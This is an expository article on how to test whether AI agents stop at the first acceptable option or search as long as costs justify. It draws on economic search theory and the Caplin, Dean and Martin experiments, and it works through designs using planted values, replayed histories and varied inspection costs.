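# Testing whether AI agents stop at the first acceptable option or search as far as costs justify

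## Two stopping rules that can look the same

Many decisions are searches, in which someone looks at options one at a time and decides after each look whether to take one of them or keep looking. House sellers search through offers, job seekers through jobs, and AI shopping agents through product pages. Each look, or *inspection*, reveals the value of one option and takes money, time or computing power. The searcher can only guess at the values of uninspected options, and the *quality distribution* describes how likely each value is.

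An agent can decide when to stop searching by one of two classic rules. Under *first-acceptable stopping*, commonly called satisficing, the agent stops at the first option that meets a preset standard, its *aspiration level*, regardless of what further search would cost or yield. Under *cost-optimal search*, the agent continues exactly as long as the expected gain from one more inspection exceeds the cost of that inspection. Such an agent is a maximizer in the sense that it gets the best expected result after subtracting search costs. The difference matters to anyone who trains an agent, because a maximizer will search further when search costs fall or the possible gains grow, while a satisficer with the same record so far will not.

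The difficulty is that the same record can come from either rule, down to the last click.

### Simon's house seller

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that economists assume too much about how people choose. In their models, a person assigns a definite payoff to every outcome, ranks all the payoffs and, where outcomes are uncertain, knows the probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity, and proposed a simpler scheme in which a payoff is either satisfactory or not.

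In Simon's main example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, though any sane owner would prefer $25,000. Simon answers this objection by pointing out that offers may arrive in sequence, so that the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In that case "take the first satisfactory offer" is a complete instruction. It also requires little search. When Simon tried a similar procedure on two middle-game chess positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly 10²⁴ legal variations that sixteen moves allow.

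In a footnote that matters more for testing than the chess example, Simon remarks that the procedure removes the need to estimate what additional information would cost. Because the rule doesn't include the cost of search, an agent that stops at the first acceptable option has no reason to change its behavior when that cost changes.

Simon thought that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when satisfactory ones are hard to find. A fixed aspiration level is the simplest case and gives the most precise predictions.

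The appendix to the same paper works out the best acceptance price for the house. On any given day, it equals the sale price the owner can expect if the house does not sell that day and the owner sets the best possible prices from then on. To compute it, the owner needs virtually complete information about the offers that may come on all later days. An owner without that information will start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Both rules therefore appear in Simon's paper, and both compare an offer with a set price, but the owner calculates that price from possible future offers under one rule and adjusts it in response to past offers under the other.

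### Search as something one pays for

Economists approached the problem by studying prices. Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) starts from the fact that sellers ask different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, for example, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. A buyer who wants the lowest price has to canvass sellers, which Stigler called search.

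Search has diminishing returns. Suppose half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. A second visit brings the expected lowest price down to $2.25, a third to $2.125 and a fourth to $2.0625. If a visit costs ten cents and the buyer wants one unit, the third visit is worth making because it saves an expected 12.5 cents, but the fourth is not because it saves only 6.25. According to Stigler, the amount of search is best when the cost of searching equals its expected marginal return.

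Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many sellers to canvass. Burdett and Judd (1983), in *Equilibrium Price Dispersion*, call this nonsequential search. Its weakness shows in the example, where a buyer who planned three visits and hears $2 at the first still makes the other two, even though no seller charges less.

*Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970) models an unemployed worker who decides after every offer whether to accept it or keep searching. The worker knows the distribution of wages for their skills and pays a constant cost for each period of search. McCall showed that the best policy is to refuse every offer below a single critical number and accept any offer above it. At that number, the cost of generating one more offer equals the expected return from waiting for it. Later writers call this number the *reservation value*.

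Let the best value found so far be *b*, and let the searcher have *recall*, the possibility of going back to an option inspected earlier. One more inspection turns up a value X. If X is lower than *b*, the searcher keeps *b* and has gained nothing. If X is higher, the gain is X − *b*. The expected gain from one more inspection is therefore

E[max(X − *b*, 0)],

and it shrinks as *b* grows, because there is less and less room above *b*. At some value *z* it has shrunk to exactly the cost *c* of an inspection:

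E[max(X − *z*, 0)] = *c*.

That *z* is the reservation value. Below it another inspection is worth its price, and above it the searcher should stop.

This comparison looks only one inspection ahead, but a longer plan would do no better. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, lecture slides from Columbia University, shows this by working backward from the end. With one option left, the comparison is the whole problem. With two left and a best value below *z*, the searcher should go on, since inspecting one more is worthwhile. If the best value is instead above *z*, the searcher knows it will stop after the next inspection whatever it finds, so a longer plan amounts to a single inspection, which is not worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to any number of remaining options, and *z* is the same at every step.

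### The running example

The rest of the discussion uses a simple task in which each option's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The agent may go back to earlier options, and its score is the value of the option it chooses minus *c* points for each inspection.

If the best value so far is *b*, the next option has a (100 − *b*)/100 chance of beating it, and when it does, the average improvement is (100 − *b*)/2. The expected gain is the product, (100 − *b*)²/200.

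| Best value so far | Chance that the next is better | Average improvement if it is | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 70 | 30% | 15 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |

Setting the expected gain equal to *c* and solving gives

*z* = 100 − √(200*c*),

which holds for costs up to 50. Ferguson, in the textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models*, derives the same formula on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds that when options never run out the best rule is the same with recall as without it. A searcher who follows the rule has no use for recall: anything worth returning to would have ended the search when it first came up.

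At a cost of 2 points per inspection, the reservation value is 80. One option in five is worth 80 or more, so the search takes five inspections on average, though a fifth of searches end at the first inspection and about one in ten goes past the tenth. The accepted option is worth 90 on average and the inspections cost 10, which leaves an expected score of 80. This equals *z* because McCall's critical number is also the expected return from searching optimally. An agent that fixed the number of inspections in advance, as Stigler's buyer does, would do best with six and score about 73.7 on average.

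These averages assume that the agent never runs out of options. If only twenty are available, the mean search length drops slightly, to 4.9, and the threshold stays at 80.

A second agent, the first-acceptable stopper, computes nothing. It accepts the first option that reaches its aspiration level of 80. If both agents see the values 34, 71, 58 and 83, in that order, the cost-optimal searcher passes over 34. At 71, it continues because the expected gain from another look is 4.2 points and a look costs 2. It continues after 58 for the same reason, since its best option is still 71. At 83, the expected gain falls to 1.4 points, so it stops. The first-acceptable stopper rejects the first three values because they are below 80, and takes 83. Both agents score 75.

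The two agents would stop at the same option in any other sequence too, so ten thousand more runs at this cost would only give a more precise estimate of their shared threshold.

### Why a threshold proves so little

Cost-optimal search in this task follows a threshold rule, as satisficing does, so a clean threshold is not evidence against optimization. An agent that passes over everything below 80 and takes the first option above it could be satisficing, like Simon's house seller, or optimizing. After deriving the optimal rule, Dean comments that "this sounds exactly like satisficing", with the caveat that the result rests on rather specific assumptions, among them that the searcher learns nothing about the quality distribution while searching.

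A threshold of 80 at a cost of 2 isn't much evidence *for* optimization either, even though 80 is the optimal threshold. The agent may favor 80 because it is a round number. Or it may have learned a threshold that suited training tasks with costs near 2, and now apply it whatever the cost.

An agent may still be optimizing if its threshold differs from the one the experimenter calculates. Suppose the agent stops at 60 when each inspection costs 2 points. A threshold of *a* is optimal when an inspection costs (100 − *a*)²/200, which for 60 comes to 8 points, so the agent may be acting on a hidden cost of 6 points in addition to the experimenter's 2. Alternatively, the cost may really be 2 and the agent may expect worse options than there are. If it believes that values run evenly from 0 to about 78, then 60 is the best place to stop. A threshold of 90 would be optimal if it believed that values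 run up to about 111. McCall worked through such errors for job seekers, who search too long if they overestimate the wages open to them and stop too soon if they underestimate them, though in both cases they are optimizing given their mistaken beliefs.

In this task, every fixed threshold between 0 and 100 is optimal for some search cost. Even if the cost is held fixed, a suitable belief can often make the same threshold optimal. An agent's behavior in a single condition could therefore mean either that it satisfices or that it optimizes with a cost or belief we don't know.

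Beliefs also matter because they affect whether the agent faces risk or uncertainty. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, finds satisficing typically inferior to optimization under risk but often highly effective under uncertainty. The running example is meant as a case of risk, with known odds, but it is one only if the agent knows the distribution and believes it. An agent that distrusts the announced odds faces a different problem, for which a fixed standard might be sensible.

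### What the observer can see

So far, we have assumed that the observer sees every option the agent inspects. Often the observer has less information. For example, a shopping agent may report which laptop it bought, but nobody kept a list of the pages it opened.

Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, show how little such a report can establish. Their decision maker searches the options, stops at some point and takes the best one seen. Suppose this person picks *x* one day and *y* on another, though both are on offer each time. That would be a contradiction for someone who knows all the options and has stable preferences, but a person who searches may never have come across *x* on the second day. Caplin and Dean conclude that if the search is invisible, a model of this form can accommodate any final choices.

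The version with a satisficing threshold is no easier to test from choices alone. Dean, in *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, a Princeton course handout, considers fixed and varying search orders separately. If the agent always searches in the same order, its choices match those of a maximizer who ranks the acceptable options by their place in the list and puts the unacceptable ones below them, in order of value. If the order can vary without our observing it, the model can explain any set of choices, because we can assume that every option is acceptable and that the agent always chose the first one it saw.

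To address this problem, Caplin and Dean propose recording the final choice and also which option the person would take at each earlier moment if the search ended there. In the laboratory version, which they were developing with Daniel Martin, participants highlight their current favorite and may change it as often as they like. The option highlighted at a random moment they cannot foresee counts as their choice. Participants therefore do best by keeping the highlight on the best option they have found so far.

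An exercise in Dean's Columbia slides shows how tracking a searcher's favorite over time can rule out a fixed threshold. The available options are worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In one round the favorite moves from 2 to 4 to 8, and the search ends. In another it moves from 2 to 6 to 8 to 10. Stopping at 8 with 10 still undiscovered implies a threshold of 8 or lower, but continuing past 8 in the second round implies a threshold above 8, so no fixed threshold fits both rounds. The final choices alone, 8 and 10, would have been compatible with a fixed threshold, because the searcher could have found 10 before 8 in the second round.

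Caplin and Dean also note that the threshold strategy is optimal for someone with a fixed cost of search. Their richer data can therefore show whether an agent uses a threshold, but not where the threshold came from.

Even a record of which options the agent opened can be nearly uninformative if the observer does not know how much the agent *learned* by opening them. *Feasible Search Behavior* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2024, revised November 2026) studies this problem. The searcher in the model always optimizes. It faces several closed boxes, pays to open each one, must open at least one, and finally takes a box it has opened. The observer does not know the information structure, which is how precisely looking inside a box reveals its worth. Sato and Shirakawa describe search behavior by the probability that the searcher opens each box, and call a behavior feasible if it is optimal under some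 information structure.

If the boxes do not differ too much from one another, a single information structure provably makes *every* feasible behavior optimal by leaving the searcher indifferent.

A small example illustrates their formulas. Suppose there are twenty options, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each inspection costs 2 points. On average, one inspection in 26 reveals an option that is certainly worth 100, and the rest leave the option with an expected value of 48. For an agent holding a 48, another inspection offers a one-in-26 chance of gaining 52, which is worth exactly the 2 points it costs, so the agent does equally well by stopping or continuing. It may always stop after one inspection, continue until it finds a sure 100 or runs out of options, which takes about 14 inspections on average, or do anything in between. An observer who sees only how many options the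 agent opens could call it lazy or thorough, even though it would be optimizing in either case, with the same inspection cost and the same beliefs about the options.

Some search patterns can still be ruled out as optimal. In this small case, an agent that averaged more than about 14 inspections could not be optimizing at a cost of 2 under any information structure. But search data reveal little about the cost itself. Sato and Shirakawa find that when the boxes are alike, the observed search fits every inspection cost from zero up to some ceiling, so the data can put an upper limit on the cost but cannot show that it was above zero. Adding the final choices helps little, because when the boxes offer the same average value net of cost, one information structure again supports every feasible combination of search and choice.

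Their observer does not see what the searcher saw, but the experimenter in the running example knows the exact value that each inspection reveals. The remaining unknowns are the agent's beliefs about the options it has not opened and the cost it attaches to opening them. A test has to fix both, by giving the agent a true description of the quality distribution and charging a stated number of points for each inspection.

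To tell the two rules apart, a test has to change one rule's threshold and leave the other's alone. Dean's Princeton handout notes that predictions about how a threshold moves with its surroundings come from optimization, not from the bare satisficing model. In the running example, both agents stop at 80 when the cost is 2. Changing the cost makes the cost-optimal searcher recompute its threshold but leaves the first-acceptable stopper's at 80.

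## Setting up the task and recording the search

This comparison is hard to run on everyday agent tasks. An agent looking for a good laptop under $900, for example, weighs price against screen, weight and reviews. It sees twenty products on one results page, isn't told the cost of an inspection, and may stop only because its software cuts it off. We cannot compute a reservation value for such an agent because the task supplies none of the numbers in the formula. In a usable task, the options have values on a single scale, each inspection reveals one option, the agent knows the inspection cost and the quality distribution, and the agent decides when to stop.

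### What the task has to fix

In a stopping test, each option should carry a single number, the score the agent gets for taking it, and the options should be the same in every other way. Language models react strongly to other details, and the experimenter doesn't know how much those details are worth to the model. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models, most of them current that year, chose between two products in a web shop. For 14 of the models, a higher customer rating raised the chance of choosing a product by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. When price and rating were equal, a label such as "best seller" raised GPT-4o's chance of choosing the product by 62 points. If an agent in such a shop passes over one backpack and stops at the next, we don't know how much more it valued the second one.

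Each inspection has to reveal exactly one of these numbers. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and each of its queries returns up to ten paragraphs at once. When that agent stops, we cannot tell which paragraph was good enough. The environment should also open only one page per turn, because many agents can send several requests in one turn, and an agent that opens five pages together has committed to five inspections in advance, like Stigler's buyer. *Rational Choice Overload* (De Lara and Dean, 2024) used an equivalent design with people. Participants pressed a button to uncover each option, in an order the experimenters controlled, and could stop at any point and take any option they had uncovered.

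An agent that isn't told how quality is distributed across the options can look worse at searching than it is, because missing information can be mistaken for a poor stopping rule. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) hid a prize in one of three boxes. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, could commit to a box or first check one, which shrank its eventual reward by a stated factor. Ding and colleagues derive the optimal policy for this game. The model followed it in 23 percent of games when it knew the factor but not how likely each box was to hold the prize, and in 94 percent when the prompt also gave those probabilities.

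All the options should also come from a single distribution that the agent knows. In de Lara and Dean's main treatment, the options in a set came from either a better or a worse distribution, and participants knew this. A run of poor options was then a reason to stop, since it suggested a poor set. Stopping for that reason is sensible, but it is hard to distinguish from having a low aspiration level. A control group drew from a single known distribution, which avoids this problem. De Lara and Dean explained the distributions in words and pictures and also let participants experience them. An agent's instructions can describe the distribution in a sentence and include a sample of practice draws.

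The cost of each look should be subtracted from the score, as in the running example. A multiplying factor like the one in the box game is a reasonable model of delay, but it makes another look cost more for an agent that already holds a better option. At a factor of 0.95, one more look costs at least 4 points for an agent holding an 80 and at least 2 for an agent holding a 40.

Finally, the agent has to be free to keep searching. The Wikipedia agent can search at most four times. In the running example, a cap of four inspections would cut short 41 percent of searches by an agent with a threshold of 80, and a cap of ten would cut short 11 percent. With twenty options and no other limit, the same agent would run out of options about once in ninety runs. Merely announcing a limit can also spoil the data. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when tool-using agents quit, found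 that agents with a stated step budget tended to stop at the deadline.

### Converting a shop or a folder

Researchers have already built most of what a shopping version needs. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduces ACES, a mock store that an agent browses as it would a real one. The experimenter sets the product range. Cherep and colleagues place software between an existing shop and the agent to edit each page before the agent sees it. They used it to add a marketing line below a product's title, and the same method can add a quality score.

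To turn either shop into a stopping test, a researcher would list twenty laptops on the results page, with neutral names and the same photo and price, and show a quality score on each product page. The instructions would explain that scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, that the agent earns the score of the laptop it buys minus 2 points for every page it opens, and that it may buy any laptop it has looked at, at any time. Putting a laptop in the cart would end the run.

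A file search works the same way. A folder holds twenty files, the first line of each file is its score, and the agent has to submit one file. The agent can't have the usual command line, because a single search command could print all twenty scores and count as only one look. It needs just two tools, one to open a file and one to submit it. The file names should be random strings. Ding and colleagues also built a file-reading task, in which a file's name hints at its format, and the most likely format for a given name is correct about 67 percent of the time. That suits their purpose, but in a stopping test, hints of this kind would give each file its own quality distribution and therefore its own reservation value.

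All this control makes the task less realistic. A capable model may recognize the stripped-down shop as a textbook stopping problem and work out the formula, which it might never do on a real shopping trip. Keeping the shop's ordinary look and wording helps a little.

### The log

For each run, the log needs the options in the order the agent opened them, the value each one showed, the step at which the agent committed, and the option it took. The search from the running example would look like this, with the fifth column computed afterwards:

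| Inspection | Option | Value | Best so far | Expected gain from one more | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 34 | 34 | 21.8 | go on |
| 2 | 5 | 71 | 71 | 4.2 | go on |
| 3 | 17 | 58 | 71 | 4.2 | go on |
| 4 | 9 | 83 | 83 | 1.4 | take option 9 |

The *observed threshold* is the value that best separates the options at which an agent stopped from those after which it kept searching. In this run, it is between 71 and 83.

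The log should record the values the agent saw, which are not always the ones the environment had prepared to show. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' software never showed the agent the same document twice, so what it read at a given step could differ from the top ten search results. They analyzed the list of documents actually shown.

With such a log, we can check whether the agent uses a threshold at all. Dean's *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (2017) lists two predictions of satisficing. The searcher takes the last option it looked at, unless it has looked at all of them, and it becomes more likely to stop as its best option so far gets better. (Cost-optimal search predicts the same in the running example.) Dean then describes a test on book purchases in the browsing records of 152,000 people. Some buyers did not buy from the last store they had visited, and the prices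 they saw had no effect on whether they kept searching. But the records contained a price only for the store where the person bought the book, so the analysts had to estimate the other stores' prices from recent purchases. Errors in those estimates could have made a real threshold harder to detect. Dean also cautions that the data set does not have much statistical power.

### Planted values and repeated histories

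Drawing option values at random wastes many runs. Suppose an inspection costs 8 points, so that the reservation value is 60, while an agent that stops at the first acceptable option accepts only those worth 80 or more. The two rules disagree only about options worth between 60 and 80. In half of all random sequences, the first option worth 60 or more is also worth 80 or more, so both agents stop there and the run doesn't distinguish between them.

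The remedy is a *planted value*, an option value that the experimenter sets between the thresholds the two rules predict. If the first three pages show 34, 51 and 70, the cost-optimal searcher takes the 70, because another look would gain 4.5 points on average and cost 8. The first-acceptable stopper keeps searching, because 70 is below its threshold.

Planting values is slightly misleading, since the agent is told they are random. One planted sequence looks unremarkable, but an agent that remembered earlier runs might notice that a 70 keeps appearing third, so each run should start with an empty memory. An experimenter who wants the instructions to be strictly true can draw every value at random and wait for runs that show two values below 60 followed by one between 60 and 80. About 7 percent of runs will.

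With an agent, the experimenter can also rerun the same search with one thing changed, because the agent's history at any step consists of text and the state of a program, and both can be copied. For example, the experimenter can restart the run in the table just before the fourth page opens, with a 77 on that page instead of the 83. If the agent stops again, the next rerun uses 74, and if it goes on, the next uses 80. If the agent responds consistently, four reruns narrow the gap between 71 and 83 to less than a point. If its responses vary, running many copies at each value gives its probability of stopping there. No experiment on people allows this, because a person who has seen the fourth value cannot return to the state they were in before seeing it.

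Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used this method on a large scale. For each of the 23,322 documents their agent had read across 1,000 questions, they deleted the document, replayed the rest of the search from the logged history, and compared the final answer, the quality of the next query and the number of turns with those from the original run. To limit chance differences, they used identical hardware and set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable next word. They note that the model's output can still vary under these conditions. It is therefore worth re-running some histories unchanged to measure how often the agent's decisions vary by chance.

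The copy has to include the hidden state, meaning what the agent cannot see. In the laptop shop, this is mainly the scores on the unopened pages. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a simulated environment that restores a saved moment exactly, so that two branches have bit-for-bit identical pasts and differ in one controlled change. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that replay measures the intended difference, provided the hidden state is restored faithfully. The agent's own reasoning is also part of its history, and if the model's provider withholds that text, a restart from the visible messages only approximates the original run.

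### A precedent with people

The closest precedent is the laboratory experiment in *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011). Undergraduates at New York University chose among sums of money written as arithmetic in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". The experiment used words because these students made almost no mistakes with numerals. Its six treatments combined three set sizes (10, 20 or 40 options) with two levels of complexity (three or seven additions and subtractions per option). The values followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4 and a maximum of $35, so small amounts were common and large ones rare. The instructions included a graph of this distribution. For each set size, the experimenters generated twelve lists of values and used the same lists at both levels of complexity.

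The sums were hard enough to make people search. In an ordinary version of the task, with no time limit and payment for the final choice, 22 students missed the best option in 38 percent of rounds, and in 65 percent of the rounds that had 40 options of seven operations each.

The main experiment had 76 participants and used the payment scheme that Caplin and Dean had proposed, which paid participants for the option they had selected at a random moment. That moment fell within 120 seconds and was more likely to be early than late. Participants could end a round early by pressing a button. Caplin, Dean and Martin discarded the 94 rounds in which the participant didn't press it in time, leaving 972.

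*Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) adds an inference about the options that a person never selected. Someone who follows a threshold but ends a round with an option below it must have looked at the entire set.

### Two tests of the search

One test is whether people work through the options one at a time and keep the best. If they do, every switch should go to an option worth more than the one before. For each participant, Caplin, Dean and Martin computed the largest share of observations consistent with this, and compared it with the shares for 1,000 simulated participants who switched at random. They classed 68 of the 76 participants as sequential searchers, meaning that their shares were higher than those of 95 percent of their simulated counterparts. Almost 70 percent of participants had a share above 0.9.

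The other test asks whether a single threshold separates stopping from continuing. Caplin, Dean and Martin assumed that everyone in a treatment has the same threshold *t*, but applies it with some random error each time. The probability of stopping at an option worth *v* dollars is then

P(stop) = Φ(*v* − *t*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone who holds an option worth exactly *t* stops half the time. At a dollar more the probability is 84 percent, and at a dollar less it is 16 percent. The estimate is the *t* that makes the recorded stops and continuations most likely.

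The table gives these estimates for the 68 sequential searchers. For each estimate, it also gives the expected gain, derived from the distribution of values, from looking at one more option when holding one of exactly that value.

| Options in the set | Threshold, three operations | Expected gain there | Threshold, seven operations | Expected gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $0.36 | $6.36 | $0.81 |
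| 20 | $11.18 | $0.24 | $9.95 | $0.33 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $0.08 | $10.84 | $0.26 |

The thresholds described behavior fairly well. Participants stopped above the threshold and continued below it in about 86 percent of cases with the simple sums and 78 percent with the complicated ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from random decisions. A rule based on elapsed time fitted poorly.

Caplin, Dean and Martin also considered whether people had looked at every option but miscalculated. Explaining the final choices with 40 simple options this way would require errors with a standard deviation of about $3.54, almost as much as the average option was worth. Even with errors that large, people would miss the best option in 25 percent of those rounds, but they actually missed it in 38 percent. They would also switch to worse options much more often than they did.

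### What should have moved the threshold

The results so far fit both stopping rules. Caplin, Dean and Martin call the behavior satisficing, but they use the word for any search that ends at a threshold, even one that depends on the environment. To find out where the threshold comes from, we have to look at what changed it.

The threshold changed with complexity in the direction that cost-optimal search predicts. Longer sums take more effort, which is a *hidden cost*, a cost of searching that the experimenter did not set. A higher cost should lower the threshold, and the estimates are lower for the longer sums at every set size. (The preprint's introduction mistakenly states the reverse.) A fixed aspiration level would not have fallen, but one that adjusts, as Simon thought aspiration levels do, might also have fallen, because good options take longer to find when every sum is long.

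The threshold for simple sums rose from $9.54 to $15.54 as the set grew from 10 options to 40. Set size should not have affected it, because the reservation value is the same however many options remain, and a fixed aspiration level should not change either. If these participants were weighing costs against gains, they kept looking for an expected gain of as little as 8 cents in the largest sets but stopped once it fell below 36 cents in the smallest, although the sums were equally hard. In the slides, Dean marks the rise as "not predicted by theory".

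Perhaps people aim for something close to the best option they expect in a set. With this distribution, the best of 10 options is worth $11.70 on average, the best of 20 $14.40 and the best of 40 $17.10, so the thresholds for simple sums were between 78 and 91 percent of the expected best. Caplin, Dean and Martin suggest that the behavior comes from a habit in ordinary life, where people don't know how good the options are and have to look at more of them to learn about a larger selection. People might bring that habit into the laboratory even though the instructions tell them the distribution.

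Part of the rise may also come from how the experiment counted decisions. It recorded the options that people selected, but not those they worked out and rejected. A continuation therefore counted only if the person later switched to another option, and a stop counted only if the person's final choice was not the best in the set. For someone who holds $12 and keeps looking, the chance that at least one other option is better is 37 percent in a set of 10 and 86 percent in a set of 40. The decision to continue is therefore much more likely to be counted in large sets, which raises the estimated threshold for those sets even if people behave the same way in both. Logging every inspection avoids this problem.

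The threshold should have fallen during each round because of how the experiment paid people. Once the random moment has passed, further search earns nothing, and the longer a round lasts, the more likely it is that the moment has passed. Caplin, Dean and Martin prove that the best threshold falls during the round. If the payment times were spread over the full 120 seconds, the chance that the moment was still to come was 53 percent after half a minute and 11 percent after a minute. With these values, the best threshold drops by about $2.50 in the first half minute and by almost $9 in the first minute.

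The choices showed no sign of a threshold that falls over time. Someone with a falling threshold might pass up $11 early in one round and accept $9 late in another, but would not accept $9 early and pass up $11 late. The choices broke this restriction in 32 percent of the cases where it applied. A fixed threshold rules out both patterns, and the choices broke that broader restriction in only 24 percent of cases. There was some evidence that the threshold was lower overall under random-moment payment, since the estimate was lower than in the ordinary version of the task in four of the six treatments.

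Caplin, Dean and Martin conclude that their participants may be satisficing for Simon's original reason, which is that a rule of thumb does well enough in many environments that people do not fine-tune it to each one. The missing decline in their thresholds supports this, since anyone optimizing carefully had good reason to lower theirs. But the response to complexity is hard to reconcile with a standard that ignores search costs altogether. Because the cost was mental effort, which nobody measured, the theory could predict whether the threshold should rise or fall, but not its level.

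In an experiment on AI agents, the experimenter can copy the run at any step and tell the copy to choose immediately, while the original run continues undisturbed. This avoids paying for the choice held at a random moment, which changes the incentive to search.

However, recording every inspection does not reveal the hidden cost. De Lara and Dean covered the options so that they could record every one that their 621 participants inspected, and the participants again had to work out sums. The best value so far predicted when people stopped, as a threshold rule requires, but so did the number of options they had already uncovered. De Lara and Dean interpret this second effect as a sign of fatigue, which would make each inspection cost more than the one before. An agent that reads a score off a page has no sum to work out, but training may have given it a different hidden cost, such as a preference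 for short runs.

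## Changing the cost of each step

The most direct way to tell the two rules apart is to change only the cost of an inspection, *c*. In the running example, the reservation value is 100 − √(200*c*). When an inspection costs half a point, the reservation value is 90 and a cost-optimal searcher makes ten inspections on average. When an inspection costs 8 points, the reservation value is 60 and the average falls to two and a half. A first-acceptable stopper with an aspiration level of 80 makes five inspections on average at either cost.

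| Cost per inspection | Reservation value | Inspections, cost-optimal | Inspections, fixed 80 | Score, cost-optimal | Score, fixed 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 90 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| 4.5 | 70 | 3.3 | 5 | 70 | 67.5 |
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 | 5 | 60 | 50 |

These averages assume that options never run out. An agent with a threshold of 90 would exhaust a list of twenty options in about one run in eight, and a list of fifty in about one in two hundred. The list should be the same length at every price, because participants in Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment had higher estimated thresholds when choosing from larger sets.

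The experimenter can test these predictions by planting one value at each cost. At a cost of 8 points, the experimenter can reuse the 70 from the earlier example, which only the cost-optimal searcher takes. At a cost of half a point, the experimenter plants an 85. The first-acceptable stopper takes it, while the cost-optimal searcher continues because another inspection would gain 1.1 points on average, which is more than it costs.

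An agent that reliably refuses 85 when inspections are cheap and accepts 70 when they are expensive cannot be using a fixed standard, because it turned down the better option and took the worse one. An aspiration level between the two values would produce the opposite pattern, taking the 85 and refusing the 70. If the agent takes both or refuses both, its thresholds lie outside the range these values can test, and the experimenter has to plant lower values in the first case or higher ones in the second.

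The experiment needs at least two inspection prices, but four are better. An agent might have just two thresholds, a high one when inspections are cheap and a low one when they are expensive, and a test with only two prices could not distinguish it from an agent whose threshold follows the formula. Each run should state a single price, because an agent that sees the price change halfway through a conversation may guess what the experiment is about.

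### Why scores are a poor guide

Comparing agents' scores is a poor substitute for measuring their thresholds. At the low cost, the two rules' average scores differ by only 2.5 points. At the high cost of 8 points per inspection, the averages differ by 10, but individual scores vary far more than that. An agent with a fixed standard of 80 averages 50 points, compared with 60 for the optimal rule, and its scores have a standard deviation of about 36 because an unlucky search can run to a dozen inspections. It would take about a hundred runs to distinguish the two averages.

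Even a perfectly measured average score can show that an agent fell short of the best possible score without showing whether it searched too little or too much. At a cost of 8 per inspection, an agent that accepts anything worth 20 or more also scores 50, because on average it makes 1.25 inspections and takes an option worth 60. At a cost of half a point, thresholds of 80 and 95 both give 87.5.

The same problem affects a robotics experiment by Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ESearch-R1*. A simulated household robot receives vague instructions, such as "find the cup" in a room with several cups. It can go and look, at a cost that grows with distance; ask the user, at a cost that rises with every question; or consult its memory, at almost no cost. The researchers trained a model to balance these costs, then varied the costs of moving and asking and the rate at which the cost of further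 questions rises. At every setting, the trained agent had a lower total cost and a better cost-weighted success rate than the agents it was compared with. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it adapts its strategy.

But an agent that moves less than its rivals stays ahead whatever a move costs, even if it never changes its behavior. In the running example, an agent with a fixed threshold of 80 outscores one with a fixed threshold of 90 at every cost above 1 point, though neither reacts to the cost. To show that the robot adapts, Zhou and colleagues would have to report how often it moved and asked at each cost.

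### A cost the experimenter did not set

An agent that stops at 70 when an inspection costs 2 points may be acting on a hidden cost *h*, like the agent in the earlier example that stopped at 60. A threshold of 70 is optimal when an inspection costs 4.5 points in total, so an *h* of 2.5 points would fully explain the behavior. Any threshold that is too low would be optimal under some hidden cost, which is the main objection to inferring an agent's rule from where it stops.

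The hidden cost *h* has to stay the same when the stated cost changes. If *h* is 2.5 and the experimenter raises the stated cost to 8, the total becomes 10.5 and the best threshold is about 54. An agent using that threshold would accept a planted value of 62, while an agent with a fixed aspiration level of 70 would keep searching.

An agent that believes no option is worth more than about 89 should also stop at 70 when each step costs 2. The table shows where each of the three agents should stop at other costs.

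| Stated cost | Fixed standard of 70 | Hidden cost of 2.5 | Belief that values end at 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 78 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 76 | 79 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 70 | 54 | 51 |

At a cost of 8, a hidden cost and a pessimistic belief both put the threshold far below 70, so it hardly matters which of these two optimizing explanations is true. Low costs are better for distinguishing them, at least until the agent finds an option worth 95 and has to revise any pessimistic belief.

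A hidden cost could explain a threshold that never moves only if it exactly cancelled every change in the stated cost, which amounts to describing a fixed standard. For an agent that always stops at 80, the hidden cost would have to be 1.5 points when the stated cost is 0.5, zero when it is 2, and minus 6 when it is 8. The agent would have to dislike inspections when the stated cost is low and enjoy them when it is high.

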